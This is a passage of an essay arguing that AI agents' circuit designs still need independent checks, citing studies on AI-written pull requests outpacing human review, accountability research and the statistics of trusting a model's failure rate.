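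On a human team, two people may read an ambiguous sentence differently, argue about it and discover the ambiguity. Two copies of a model are more likely to interpret it the same way. Generating several versions of a test from differently worded prompts and comparing them can reveal some differences in interpretation, and it takes little effort.

Developers can supply much of this with better notes, more instruments and clear permission to ask questions, so the gap is partly due to today's agent harnesses. Until they do, running more simulations won't help, because the offset limit is missing from the criteria. Someone outside the loop needs to read the criteria for the agent's designs.

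### More designs than people can review

In June 2025, a company set out to double its programmers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study by Carnegie Mellon and Stanford researchers, followed 802 of the company's developers until April 2026. The researchers counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting.

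| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger in absolute numbers than in percentages. If the rows have the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to 99 for every 100 originally submitted. People also commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 instead of 39, but they couldn't keep up.

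The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss outages, code that is hard to maintain and defects nobody has found yet. The developers also chose when to use AI, and the company may have tended to label safer changes as AI-written.

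This is the best evidence here against the need for more human review. If a third of the changes got no human review and reversals didn't rise, perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary. But the company still ran automated reviews on most changes, and it could undo a bad change the next day, which a chip company can't do after fabrication.

Other studies disagree about how AI affects review. Suzhen Zhong and colleagues found 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code in 278,790 review conversations, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, although each review took about 20 percent longer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for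 changes without detectable AI use. Reviewers seem to be reading everything less closely, including their colleagues' work.

The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) did not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much code. Different models can also make the same mistake. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three companies' models to predict success before any work began, all three agreed on 87 percent of the tasks, and only 13 percent of those agreements were correct.

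Diode's process produced about 250 circuit reference designs in two weeks. If a careful review takes two hours, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, or about six engineers working full-time for the same two weeks. A DRC takes seconds per board and is as thorough on the last board as on the first, so engineers can spend those hours on the datasheet errors and missing criteria that it can't detect.

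This reason for outside checks will probably last, and it gets stronger as models get faster. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per design but produces 100 times as many designs still makes ten times as many mistakes. A company that tripled its engineering staff without hiring reviewers would have the same problem, so this reason has little to do with how models think.

### Who answers for the design

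If an amplifier fails in a customer's product, somebody can ask the engineer who designed it what went wrong. The engineer may lose a promotion, a job or a licence, and knows this while deciding whether to run another simulation. An agent faces no such loss, and the session in which it made the decision has usually ended by the time the failure appears.

Companies already carry most of the financial risk. Intel, not its engineers, paid for the Pentium's faulty division circuit. Companies can also be held responsible for what an agent designs, so the customer may be no worse off. But the pressure on the person or program doing the work changes.

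In a 1999 review, the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under particular conditions. It works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain their decision process to someone whose opinion they don't know. People who already know what the boss wants tend to give the boss that answer, and people who have already decided tend to defend their decision. A design review in which an engineer must explain each choice to independent colleagues comes close to meeting the conditions for careful thinking.

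The person who approves an agent's design is responsible for choices they didn't make and may not have understood. *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Duma and colleagues, reports that people involved in reviewing AI-written changes often steered the agent instead of reviewing the code independently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests received human approval without a comment. Some of those reviewers surely read the code carefully, but the approval alone doesn't show whether they did.

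An engineer who approves an agent's amplifier needs a record of the checks, not just the agent's summary. A useful record would list the exact netlist, the checks that ran on it, the conditions they covered, the raw results and any untested requirements. The same record helps engineers sign off on a colleague's work, but they can ask the colleague about whatever it leaves out, while with an agent the record may be all they have.

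This reason will still apply as models improve. A model that designs excellent amplifiers still can't pay for a recall or lose a licence, so someone who can will need to take responsibility for its designs, and that person will need evidence that they work.

### What better models still need

Better models need less help. Guidance for Anthropic's Fable 5, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, warns that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and suggests removing those that no longer improve the results. Anthropic's own agents stopped needing restarts when a newer model arrived. People who expect the apparatus around agents to shrink have good evidence where instructions and restarts are concerned.

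The same guidance advises users to keep giving the model success criteria to check its results against, as with previous models. These criteria help the agent work, but they don't prove to anyone else that the design is right. Plans, reminders about phase margin and simulations during the repair loop are meant to improve the design, and a team can drop any that don't. An independent final simulation tests whether the design meets the requirement. Because the same SPICE program can run both kinds of simulation, a team can easily drop the final one along with those in the repair loop.

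A team can only find out whether a model is good enough to trust by checking its work. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each independent design. The chance of seeing no failures in n designs is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. To be reasonably sure that fewer than one design in 1,000 is wrong, the team would need about 3,000 designs in a row with no failures, and a check that would catch any failure. The team would have to start counting again for a new model or a new kind of circuit.

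By this standard, 50 boards without a failure show only that an engineer's failure rate is below about 6 percent. Companies still trust engineers with such records enough to employ them, but they also simulate the engineers' boards to get evidence about the boards themselves.

Even excellent designers make mistakes that appear only when the parts are combined. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail under real operating conditions even though every block is correct, the tests cover everything and the formal proofs succeed. The causes are often assumptions about how hardware, software and power supply interact, which different teams never wrote down. A single capable model designing all of these parts might avoid some of the misunderstandings. But it could also make the same wrong assumption in every part, and checking the parts against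 each other would then not reveal the mistake.

Engineers already use AI in the checks themselves. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8 percent of survey participants use some form of AI or machine learning in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent use it broadly across the process. Participants named trust and explainability among the main obstacles.

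At some point an additional check stops being worth its price. If a share q of designs is wrong, the check catches a share d of those, and each missed fault costs L, the check is worth up to

q × d × L

per design. Take a hobbyist's six-dollar board, a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time and a check that catches 90 percent of the faults. The check is worth 54 cents, so the hobbyist may reasonably skip it and order the board. Now take a chip on which a mistake costs $5 million in masks and delay, with a model that is wrong only once in 1,000 designs. The same check is worth $4,500 every time.
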